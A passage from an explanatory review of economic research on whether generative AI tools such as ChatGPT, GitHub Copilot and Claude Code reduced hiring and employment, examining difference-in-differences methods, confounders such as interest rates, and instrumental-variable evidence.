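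Crane and Soto's regression is no more specific to ChatGPT, and they describe November 2022 only as the most natural breakpoint. When they drop 2022 and 2023 entirely, the estimated slowdown grows from 3.2 to 4.4 points a year, so the result doesn't depend on that date. The gap between coders and their benchmark widened significantly only in mid-2024. A statistical test that searches for a break at any date finds one in June 2022, five months before the release. Crane and Soto think this break blends the end of the pandemic with a later change.

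Both Tucker and Westby et al. come closer, because they test whether something changed at the release itself. *You're (not) Hired* reports that hires to fill vacated jobs fell discontinuously at that time compared with older workers in the same industries, although some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Vacancies should respond first, then hires, then headcount, so an immediate fall in vacancies and hires is compatible with a slow decline in headcount. But use of the tool is unlikely to explain an immediate fall, since few firms can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks. Managers may have stopped hiring in anticipation, or something else may have affected the same firms in the same months. Westby et al. mention that junior software vacancies began to contract relative to senior ones in mid-2022, before the release, across all the industries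 they studied.

In Westby and colleagues' sample, seven of the twelve months from the release onwards fall entirely after GPT-4 came out, so the 14 percent is at best the combined effect of both models.

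## Testing whether something else caused the change

A gap between exposed and less exposed work that opened after November 2022 measures displacement only if nothing else caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists two other possible causes that Crane and Soto also list, the tax change and the steepest rise in interest rates for four decades. It adds that software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, with their job advertisements peaking in early 2022 and then falling sharply, and that remote work changed which jobs firms gave to beginners.

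Higher interest rates, the end of a hiring boom, a slump among technology firms and remote work each probably hurt office work more than manual work, and office work also gets the highest AI exposure scores. But their effects should differ in ways a researcher can test. If interest rates caused the gap between more and less exposed occupations, it should be widest in the occupations most sensitive to borrowing costs and narrow some time after rates fall. If employers are reversing a hiring boom, the decline should stop once employment returns to its level before the boom. Excluding technology firms should remove the effect of their slump from the estimate, and remote work should matter little in jobs that nobody can do from home.

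### Unemployment claims before ChatGPT

The easiest test is to plot the two groups from several years before the release and see when they diverge. Frank and colleagues did this with unemployment insurance records. American states report each month how many people are claiming benefits and which of 22 broad occupational groups they last worked in. The researchers compared these claims with employment to roughly estimate the probability of claiming benefits for each occupation, state and month from January 2015 to October 2025.

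Workers in exposed occupations usually have a 20 to 80 percent lower risk of unemployment than workers in unexposed ones. This gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when office workers could stay at home, and then shrank sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In some quarters of 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. Risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the release, although an effect of ChatGPT should have grown as more firms adopted it. The earlier release of GitHub Copilot can't explain the rise in risk, which also affected office clerks, engineers and lawyers. Frank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's launch is a "faulty natural experiment" for studying AI and jobs.

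Benefit claims miss people who never got a job, and the payroll evidence shows the damage in hiring, so Frank and colleagues turned to the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million workers. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations than earlier classes did at the same stage, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. The least exposed jobs showed no such shortfall. But after the release, the class of 2022 was also under-represented in the top seven of ten salary bands, which suggests a bad market for graduates generally.

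The graphs are better evidence than the formal dating of the break. Frank and colleagues dated it with an algorithm that searched for months in which the average level of risk shifted. In all five exposure groups, it found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. But they had required at least 12 months between breaks, and these are exactly 12 months apart. Once the algorithm had put a break in April 2022, it could not put another at ChatGPT's release that November, whatever the data looked like. The April 2022 break also appears in the least exposed occupations, so it doesn't show a change specific to exposed work.

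### The dispute over interest rates

Frank and colleagues also estimated how closely the shrinking advantage follows interest rates. They regressed the logarithm of unemployment risk on an occupation's exposure, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, an indicator for the months after ChatGPT's release, and products of these variables. Without the product of exposure and the policy rate, ChatGPT's release seems to raise the risk in a fully exposed occupation by about 80 percent relative to an unexposed one. Adding that product makes the estimated effect negative and statistically insignificant.

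This regression can't really distinguish between the two causes. The policy rate exceeded 3 percent in only two months before the release, October and November 2022, so nearly every month with high rates comes after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as their central point, since a study that measures effects from November 2022 has the same problem.

One way to test whether interest rates caused the change is to compare occupations instead of dates. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to past changes in monetary policy. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive on average; construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. In both the more sensitive and the less sensitive half of occupations,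 employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind.

The answer is only as reliable as the sensitivity estimates, which predate 2020, mainly capture effects on goods-producing industries, and don't separate young workers from old ones. They would barely capture the effect of a software start-up freezing hiring in 2022 because its investors had become cautious.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a stronger argument based on timing. The gap in ADP's payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. Monetary policy works with a delay, but this would be a very long one. However, when they compared exposure groups within the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. A 2024 start is fairly consistent with AI as the cause, because few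 firms had reorganised around it by 2023. The date is uncertain, though, because the within-firm estimates are unstable.

### Education and remote work

A researcher can also add another possible cause to the regression as a control and see whether the estimate shrinks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this when comparing employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. The figures are percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

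| Control added | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Accounting for remote work changes the payroll estimate little. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, however, found that it greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found the link, so the disagreement probably comes from the difference in data. The technology slump is a weaker explanation than remote work, because leaving out computer occupations barely changes the payroll estimate and leaving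 out technology firms reduces it only slightly. These results also count against the tax change, which mattered most to firms that employ developers.

Education is the serious problem, because controlling for it cuts the estimate by half or more, and the reduction is hard to interpret. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn from books, and occupations that need such knowledge hire graduates, then controlling for degrees removes part of the effect that the study is meant to measure. But if graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted university years in the pandemic, the control rightly removes a bias. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range.

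Splitting the sample by education helps a little. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, and education can't easily explain that. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference, as one would expect if graduates faced a general slump. The regression has trouble separating education from exposure because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 percent, so few occupations have similar education levels but very different exposure.

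Frank and colleagues used three million university syllabi to measure how much graduates' courses taught skills exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses taught more of these skills had slightly shorter job searches relative to other graduates than before, by roughly five days for each standard deviation of exposure. If AI had made the skills worthless, these graduates should have struggled most. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because the syllabi stop in 2017 and students choose their own courses.

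### Unwinding the pandemic boom

The longer payroll sample starts in 2018, so it includes the whole boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere correction would have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

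In the same figures, the decline did not speed up on average after ChatGPT's release. The first 13 points took about 29 months, from mid-2020 to November 2022, or 0.45 points a month. The next 17 took 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. With no visible break at the release, the case for AI as a cause rests on the claim that the fall should otherwise have ended in late 2022. That claim is plausible, but a correction can overshoot, and the two years before the pandemic may not have been normal either.

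### Seven months in Sweden

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used the interval to separate the two causes. With 4.6 million job advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site, they estimated

$$\ln(\text{postings}_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1(\text{PostRate}_t \times \text{High}_i) + \beta_2(\text{PostGPT}_t \times \text{High}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

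where $\text{High}_i$ is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations, $\text{PostRate}_t$ is 1 from April 2022 and $\text{PostGPT}_t$ is 1 from December 2022. The design resembles Qiao and colleagues' attempt to separate two model releases. Advertisements for exposed occupations fell by about 12 percent relative to the rest after the rate rise ($\beta_1$ = −0.127, standard error 0.039). They fell by another 6 percent after ChatGPT ($\beta_2$ = −0.062, standard error 0.038), which is not significant. Lodefalk and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in advertisements mainly to monetary policy.

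This attribution depends on the exposure score. When Eloundou and colleagues' ratings replace the study's own index, $\beta_1$ shrinks to −0.022 and $\beta_2$ grows to −0.096 and becomes significant, even though the two scores place 85 percent of occupations in the same exposure quartile. The Riksbank also kept raising rates until September 2023, so the second step includes any effect of the later rises.

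Lodefalk and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.04) between an occupation's exposure and how far its job advertisements fell in the months just after the first rate rise, which raises doubts about the first step. If that rise affected exposed and unexposed occupations alike, much of the size of $\beta_1$ probably comes from its baseline period, which includes the pandemic.

For employment, Lodefalk and colleagues compared workers within the same employer. Relative to less exposed jobs, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations hardly changed through 2023, then was 2.9 percent lower in the first half of 2024 and 5.5 percent lower a year later. Interest rates first rose in April 2022, so a fall that begins in 2024 is late to be their effect, and it fits the spread of AI tools through companies. However, the register that supplies workers' occupations ends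 in 2023, and Lodefalk and colleagues attribute part of the later decline in the raw counts to the missing codes. They think any distortion is limited, because only 13 percent of the young people who first appear in 2023 worked in the most exposed occupations. The effect still needs confirming with complete records, because it starts just as the occupation data run out.

### Placebo dates and earlier recessions

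A placebo date is an earlier month treated as if it were the release date. The researcher discards all data from after the real release and runs the same regression with the placebo date. ChatGPT can't have affected anything in 2019, so an "effect" in that year is a sign that the two groups drift apart for other reasons. The test is less useful if the later data are kept. Lodefalk and colleagues tried a placebo date of July 2022 but kept the later years, the same half-year periods and the same baseline. Their estimates for 2024 and 2025 are therefore the same as in the main event study, so the test adds little.

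Testing many placebo dates instead of one shows how large a gap can grow in ordinary times. Meng and Chen (2026) did this in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, using the government's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. They compared employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries with that in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025 the result was −0.178 on the log scale, a relative fall of about 16 percent. They repeated the calculation for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoid the 2008–2009 recession. The middle 95 percent of results lay between −0.084 and +0.083, so the recent fall is far outside the usual range. However, the windows overlap heavily and amount to only a handful of separate periods.

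The results change when the comparison includes recessions. Meng and Chen applied the same exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when no language model could have displaced anyone.

| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young workers, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
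| Older workers, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older workers, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Young workers' gap minus older workers' gap | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

Young people in exposed industries therefore did about as badly, relative to everyone else, in two episodes that had nothing to do with generative AI, so a 16 percent fall is not enough by itself to show that AI displaced workers. Unlike in both earlier episodes, there was no recession this time, and older workers in exposed industries kept their jobs. But a downturn confined to technology and office work could produce the same pattern if employers responded by freezing hiring.

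Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times to see how often chance alone produces a gap this large. This almost never happened when they shuffled across all industries ($p$ = 0.002), but it happened about one time in eight when they shuffled only within broad sectors ($p$ = 0.121). Exposed industries therefore don't stand out clearly from others in the same sector, and trouble in a few whole sectors could explain the result. They also tried to rule out interest rates as the cause, but their measure of sensitivity to monetary policy performed too poorly to settle the question.

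### When a pre-trend test finds nothing

An insignificant pre-trend test does not establish parallel trends, as Baker and colleagues' Medicaid data showed. Roth and colleagues attribute this problem to imprecise estimates. Suppose the release has no effect, but the exposed group was already falling behind the comparison group by 3 points every half-year. If the standard error is 2, the estimate for the half-year before the baseline averages 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the test detects the trend only about a third of the time. Two years after the release, the same trend has produced a gap of −12 points. If the standard error is still 2, the study will wrongly report that the release had a highly significant effect.

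Larger samples help but don't remove the problem. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports that in simulations with 1,000 units, the test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 percent of the time. Studies that pass the test also tend to exaggerate the false effect. The test is most likely to miss a downward drift when the baseline period happens to be too high, which hides the earlier decline and makes every later period look worse.

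In very large samples, the pre-trend test can fail even when the earlier gaps are small. In the Swedish registers, which contain millions of observations, it fails for every age group although the earlier estimates are between −1.6 and +1.3 percent. A researcher should look at how large the earlier gaps are, and which way they were moving, before looking at the $p$-value.

An ordinary test for pre-trends assumes that there is none and looks for evidence of one. An equivalence test assumes that there is a pre-trend larger than some tolerance, such as 2 points, and rejects that assumption only if the data rule it out, so a noisy study correctly fails. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies this test to a well-known 2004 study of policing and car theft, and finds that trends too small for the usual tests to detect could explain the published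 effect. The researcher still has to choose the tolerance, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Bounding the damage

Parallel trends never holds exactly, so a more useful question is how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a method for this in 2023. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have existed between the two groups in period $t$ without the release. Their leading version, which *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) also builds on, limits how much this gap can move after the release to $M$ times its largest movement before it:

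$$|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \le M \times \max_{s<0}|\delta_s - \delta_{s-1}| \quad \text{for } t \ge 0$$

Setting $M = 0$ means assuming parallel trends, while $M = 1$ allows departures from parallel trends after the release that are no larger than the largest one before it.

In an invented example, the gap between writers and manual workers changed by +1, −2 and +1 points in successive quarters before the release, so the largest change was 2 points. The estimated effect is −6 points in the first quarter after the release and −12 in the fourth. If the gap could have drifted by up to 2 points a quarter for other reasons, drift could account for up to 2 points of the first estimate and 8 points of the fourth.

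| $M$ | Possible effect, first quarter | Possible effect, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −12 |
| 0.5 | −7 to −5 | −16 to −8 |
| 1 | −8 to −4 | −20 to −4 |
| 2 | −10 to −2 | −28 to +4 |

The breakdown value is the smallest $M$ at which the range reaches zero. It is 3 for the first quarter and 1.5 for the fourth, although the fourth-quarter estimate is twice as large. Accounting for sampling error lowers both values. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the first-quarter breakdown value falls from 3 to about 1.5.

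Lodefalk and colleagues calculate a breakdown value of 0.25 for job advertisements after ChatGPT, meaning that a later violation a quarter as large as the worst earlier one would make the effect indistinguishable from zero. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports 0.30 for daily comments on Reddit and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. The payroll gap is fragile by this standard too. It moved an average of 0.45 points a month before the release, and the same movement over 43 months would come to about 19 points, more than the whole later decline. Its breakdown value is therefore below 1 even ignoring sampling error.

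These low values partly reflect the choice of earlier period. In Sweden and in the payroll data, that period includes the pandemic, which made exposed and unexposed work diverge more than almost anything else in recent decades. Even a quarter of that divergence would be a large shock. A researcher can report the bounds with and without 2020 and 2021, but then has to defend the claim that nothing comparable to the pandemic happened after 2022.

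A second version of the method suits groups that were already drifting steadily. In this version, described in *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), $M = 0$ means that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, and larger values allow it to bend. Lodefalk and colleagues calculated the straight-line trend for employment by hand. For workers aged 22 to 25, the earlier trend was slightly upward and would have added 0.4 percent by early 2025, so it can't explain a fall of 5.5 percent. For workers over 50, it would have added 1.9 percent, more than their measured gain of 1.3 percent, so the apparent benefit to older workers may just be a continuation of the earlier trend.

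Neither version can identify the cause. The bounds show how large another shock would have to be to explain the change, but other evidence is needed to judge whether interest rates or the end of the boom had an effect that large.

### Building a better control group

Synthetic difference-in-differences is designed to reduce violations of parallel trends rather than bound them. It weights the control groups so that their weighted average moved in parallel with the treated group before the release. It also weights the pre-release periods, giving the most weight to those in which the control groups' outcomes were most like their outcomes after the release. The final step is an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate using both sets of weights.

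Suppose there were 112, 108 and 104 writing contracts in the three quarters before the release and 94 in the quarter after it. Over the same four quarters, manual work stayed at 60 contracts and data entry fell from 95 to 90, 85 and then 80. Writing was already falling by 4 contracts a quarter before the release, and so was a control group weighted one-fifth manual work and four-fifths data entry. Compared with that group, writing lost 10 − 4 = 6 contracts after the release. Compared with manual work alone, it lost 10, because that comparison doesn't account for the earlier decline.

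In studies of AI, better matching can hide displacement, because the work that moved most like writing before the release may also be work that ChatGPT can do. If the release removed 4 data-entry contracts too, data entry would end at 76, the weighted control group would fall by 7.2, and the estimate for writing would shrink to −2.8. This may partly explain why Demirci and colleagues found a smaller fall in freelance posts with this method, since their control group included data entry. A close match before the release also doesn't account for a separate shock in 2022 that affected only the treated work.

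Lodefalk and colleagues report that the Finnish economists Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used synthetic difference-in-differences across occupations and found no effect of AI exposure on employment. Kauhanen and Rouvinen later repeated the analysis with the within-employer design of the American payroll study and again found no decline among young workers. The choice of method is therefore unlikely to explain why Finland's results differ from Sweden's. Firms in the two countries may have adopted AI at different speeds, or differences in labour laws and industries may matter. Neither study has data on which employers use AI.

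## Comparing firms and workers who got the tool at different times

Every employer got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so a study that starts from its release can only compare more exposed work with less exposed work. Researchers who know which firms use a tool, and when each started, can compare firms that do the same work. Suppose two banks employ similar programmers, and one buys a coding tool in March while the other waits until November. Both face the same interest rates and tax rules, so these are unlikely to explain a difference in their hiring that appears between March and November.

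The weakness of this comparison is that firms choose when to buy the tool, often for reasons that also affect hiring. The studies below differ mainly in how they deal with that choice.

### Staggered adoption

Economists call a spread of start dates "staggered adoption". The traditional analysis is a regression with a constant for each firm, a constant for each month and an indicator for whether the firm has the tool. This regression can give badly wrong estimates if the effect grows over time. In an invented example, two firms would each keep 100 employees without the tool. The tool removes 4 jobs in a firm's first half-year of use and a total of 12 by the end of its second.

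| Employees | First half-year | Second half-year | Third half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (tool from the second half-year) | 100 | 96 | 88 |
| Firm B (tool from the third half-year) | 100 | 100 | 96 |

Between the first and second half-years, A loses 4 jobs and B loses none, so the comparison gives the correct −4. Between the second and third, B gets the tool and loses 4 jobs while A loses another 8. The regression uses A as a control for this period because A had the tool throughout, so it estimates that the tool added 4 jobs at B. It averages −4 and +4 and gives an effect of zero, although both firms lost jobs.

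Newer methods use only firms that don't yet have the tool as controls. In the example, they give an estimate of −4 for the first half-year of use. They give no estimate for A's second half-year, because every firm has the tool by then.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) applied such a method to Claude Code, which edits files and runs programs on a developer's instructions. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit, a saved change to a software project. Public commits on GitHub, where many developers store their code, therefore show when each developer first used it. The sample has 2,813 developers who started between April and September 2025. Another 2,533, who started between October 2025 and January 2026, serve as controls only in the months before they started.

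Quispe and Xu measure the number of programming languages a developer works in, not employment. In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than predicted from the controls, compared with a pre-adoption average of 0.9. The gap shrank to 1.2 a month later and 0.7 the month after that. About two-thirds of the initial increase remains when Quispe and Xu leave out every commit that Claude co-authored. When they move each developer's adoption date twelve months earlier, the estimated effect is 0.003.

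These results don't show that Claude Code caused the increase. A developer who decides to build something in Rust, a language she doesn't know, may install Claude Code for that reason. Her first commit with Claude and her first work in Rust then fall in the same month, regardless of how much the tool helped. The test with fake dates can't reveal this, because she had no such project a year earlier. Developers were also more active in the month before their measured start. This would be expected if a new project prompted the adoption, though Quispe and Xu attribute the rise mainly to use of the tool before the first public commit.

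A study of hiring faces the same difficulty, since a firm may both buy a coding tool and recruit developers because it has decided to build a new product. Better estimators can correct the errors that come from comparing firms with different adoption dates, but they can't remove the bias that arises because firms choose when to adopt. Quispe and Xu suggest looking for changes that developers didn't choose, such as a free version that reaches some regions before others, a price change or an eligibility cut-off.

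### Growing firms adopt first

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how much the choice to adopt can distort a comparison of employment. They study 5,425 companies headquartered in the Americas or Europe that already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing large software projects that is not itself an AI tool. These companies employ about 45 million people worldwide. The monthly data, from January 2021 to June 2025, combine GitHub's records of contracts and Copilot purchases with job histories from LinkedIn profiles. A firm counts as an adopter from the first month it has at least one Copilot licence.

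In a regression with constants for each firm and month, firms employed 1.8 percent more software engineers after buying Copilot (standard error 0.7). Copilot may not have caused this increase, because future adopters were already growing faster than other firms. Between 2021 and 2022, before Copilot for Enterprise went on sale in January 2023, the number of software engineers grew by 15.6 percent at future adopters and by 10.3 percent at the other firms. A firm that is expanding its engineering staff has more reason to buy tools for them, and it would probably have kept growing without Copilot.

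Adjusting for observable differences between firms does not solve the problem. The estimate rises to 2.8 percent when Raymond and Dillon allow monthly changes to differ by industry, and is 2.2 percent when they allow them to differ by firm size.

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, an earlier study of the same product by Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, also combined LinkedIn and GitHub data and found a similarly positive result. Adopting firms were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and entry-level workers accounted for most of the increase. Baird and colleagues interpret this as a sign that higher productivity and new tasks outweigh displacement, but it could equally be a sign that growing firms adopt first.

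### Contract dates fixed before the launch

To separate the effect of Copilot from the choice to buy it, Raymond and Dillon needed an instrument, something that affects who has the tool but has no other connection with hiring. They used the scheduled review dates of firms' GitHub Enterprise contracts. Large firms restrict which software their staff may use and leave purchases to a procurement team, and a contract review gives GitHub's salespeople an opening to offer Copilot. The firms had agreed to these dates before Copilot for Enterprise existed, so a firm with a review in February 2023 heard the offer earlier than one with a review in October for reasons unrelated to its plans for 2023.

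The analysis estimates two event studies around the review:

$$A_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{\ell \neq -1} \pi_\ell \, 1\{t - R_i = \ell\} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{\ell \neq -1} \rho_\ell \, 1\{t - R_i = \ell\} + u_{it}$$

$R_i$ is the month of firm $i$'s first review after the launch, and $\ell$ counts months from that review. In the upper equation, $A_{it}$ is 1 if the firm has Copilot, so $\pi_{12}$ is the effect of the review on adoption a year later. In the lower equation, $Y_{it}$ measures hiring, so $\rho_{12}$ is the effect on hiring a year later. Each equation has its own constants for firms and months.

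The estimates are $\pi_{12}$ = 0.193 and $\rho_{12}$ = −0.087 (standard error 0.040). Out of 1,000 firms, the review led about 193 to have Copilot a year later that would not otherwise have had it. If the review changed nothing at the other 807, the whole average change in hiring came from those 193, and the change at each of them must have been larger:

$$\frac{\rho_{12}}{\pi_{12}} = \frac{-0.087}{0.193} \approx -0.45, \qquad e^{-0.45} - 1 \approx -0.36$$

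This matches the 36 percent fall in technical hiring that Raymond and Dillon report. The last step treats 0.087 as a change in the logarithm of hires, which they use when they split hiring by role. Changes in a logarithm are already proportional, so the calculation needs no separate baseline. If 0.087 were instead a fall in the monthly hiring rate in percentage points, a drop of 0.45 points would equal 36 percent only if firms had been hiring 1.25 percent of their staff a month. Across all jobs, these firms were hiring about 2.5 percent a month in 2022.

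Firms did not adjust by dismissing people. Raymond and Dillon find no detectable change in departures, and none in the number of technical staff after 12 months. The 36 percent cut in hiring could still have reduced staff numbers by too little to detect. A firm that hires 2.5 percent of its staff a month and cuts that by 36 percent would end the year with about 11 percent fewer people than otherwise. But only about a fifth of firms adopted the tool because of the review, so the average reduction across all reviewed firms would be about 2 percent, and less if hiring fell gradually.

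### Junior engineers and the amount of code in a job

The fall was concentrated among people who write code. Hiring of software engineers fell by about 35 percent at the firms that adopted because of the review, with an interval from 0.4 to 67 percent. Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code, did not change detectably. The difference between the two groups has a $p$-value of 0.11, so the evidence that the groups differed is weaker than the separate results suggest.

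Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 percent, with an interval from 1 to 85 percent. It might have fallen because firms cut the least experienced recruits first in any slowdown, or because junior jobs contain more of the work that Copilot does. To distinguish these explanations, Raymond and Dillon had a language model read a million job descriptions from before the launch and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and documenting code. When they analyzed this measure together with seniority, hiring fell more in jobs with more code, and being junior made almost no further difference (−0.012, standard error 0.040). In systems and infrastructure work, junior hiring held up as well as senior hiring.

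When jobs are grouped by occupation alone, without the split by seniority, the relationship between code and hiring is half as large and not statistically significant.

### Testing the assumptions behind the 36 percent

If the instrument only weakly predicts adoption, the ratio is unreliable, because a small error in the denominator changes it a lot. The usual measure of the instrument's strength is the F-statistic, which should be well above 10 and is about 28 here.

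The more difficult assumption is that the review affects hiring only through the purchase of Copilot. It could fail if contract reviews coincide with annual budget decisions that also set hiring. Raymond and Dillon checked occupations that generative AI can affect but Copilot can't. A year after the review, hiring had changed by +0.034 for accountants and +0.003 for financial analysts, both with standard errors of 0.043. This makes a company-wide budget cycle unlikely, although there is some sign that accountants' hiring already differed before the review ($p$ = 0.04). A cycle confined to engineering budgets is still possible, and the best evidence against it is the steady hiring of infrastructure engineers.

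The review may also have led firms that already had a few Copilot licences to buy more. The adoption measure would miss this, because it counts one licence the same as a thousand. If, for every 19 firms that started using Copilot, another 19 expanded a small trial and cut hiring by as much, the change in hiring at each affected firm would be about −0.23 (a fall of 20 percent) instead of −0.45.

The method also assumes that no firm delays buying because of its review, and that firms don't react before it. Some might have bought Copilot early, knowing a review was coming, but the monthly chance of a first purchase was flat before the review. Another assumption is that hiring depends only on whether a firm has Copilot now, and not on how long it has had it. This is the least plausible assumption, because firms need time to learn what a coding tool can replace.

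Even if every assumption holds, the 36 percent applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a scheduled review prompted them to, which economists call compliers. It excludes firms that would have bought Copilot anyway and firms that turned it down, and either group might have reacted differently. The regressions also give every firm equal weight, so a firm with 500 employees counts as much as one with 50,000. Multiplying 36 percent by the number of American software jobs would therefore be unjustified. Raymond and Dillon also point out that some of the engineers these firms did not hire will have found work at other firms.

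The interval runs from a fall of 3 percent, which would be a minor adjustment, to a fall of 65 percent, which would mean that these firms recruited only about a third of the technical staff they otherwise would have. Part of the width comes from dividing one uncertain estimate by another. If the 19.3 points were known exactly, the interval would run from about 4 to 57 percent. The timing of the reviews probably adds to the width. GitHub contracts lasted about 12 months on average, so nearly every firm had its first review within about a year of the launch, and few unreviewed firms remained as controls by the time a firm was a year past its review.

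The study is good evidence that Copilot reduced technical hiring at some firms that adopted it in 2023 and 2024, but its estimate of the size of the reduction is poor.

### Employer encouragement in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers, to find out who used chatbots. They ran the survey in late 2023 and late 2024. Each round had about 25,000 complete responses, and the later one covered 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked each person's answers to monthly official records of their earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

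The comparison uses differences in employers' chatbot policies. About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent said it allowed use and 6 percent said it prohibited use. Encouraging firms were somewhat younger and more productive than others, but a firm's observable characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so the policy looks fairly haphazard. Still, employers' choices were not dictated by a contract schedule, so the design depends on adopting and other workplaces having had similar trends before ChatGPT.

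Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Measured as a change since November 2022, the effect on earnings is close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. They also rule out effects above 2 percent on total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had ruled out average effects above 1 percent in spring 2025, as FlowingData (2025) reported.

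The 2 percent limit on earnings depends on a correction for trends. Adopters' earnings were already growing slightly faster than other people's, so the regression includes a separate straight-line trend for them. If the effect of chatbots grows steadily, that trend absorbs part of it. The correction makes a large difference to the paper's results on changing occupation. The monthly estimates, which don't include it, show that by December 2024 users had increased their work in their newest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job, but the regression with trends gives 1.3 percent. For earnings, the monthly estimates rule out only changes larger than 3 percent.

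Young workers' jobs have declined in several exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard find no sign that workplaces encouraging chatbots caused this, and they rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of young workers there. Young people hold about 8 percent of the jobs, so this limit allows a loss of about 4 percent of young workers' jobs. If every encouraging workplace had lost that much, the national share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. It actually fell by about 0.6 points, so adoption by employers could explain at most about a quarter of the decline. This upper limit is useful, but it is larger than the phrase "precise null effects" suggests.

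The workplaces being compared also differ only moderately in their use of AI. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had used chatbots at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers only encouraged use, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. Dividing the 2 percent limit on the effect of encouragement by the 11-point difference in daily use, as in the Copilot study, gives a limit of about 18 percent for a workplace that goes from no daily users to all daily users. Dividing by the 35-point difference in any use gives about 6 percent. This calculation is rough and assumes that encouragement affects hours only through the staff's own use, but it shows that the Danish results are compatible with large effects at workplaces that rely heavily on AI. The evidence on earnings is more direct, because even daily users saw no change.

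### American firms that advertise for AI staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified adopters from job advertisements. They searched 199 million American postings for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. Any firm with at least one such posting by March 2025 counts as an adopter. This gave 10,433 adopters among 281,111 firms. Adopters are much larger than the other firms, averaging about 546 employees against 108, and include many more technology and professional services firms.

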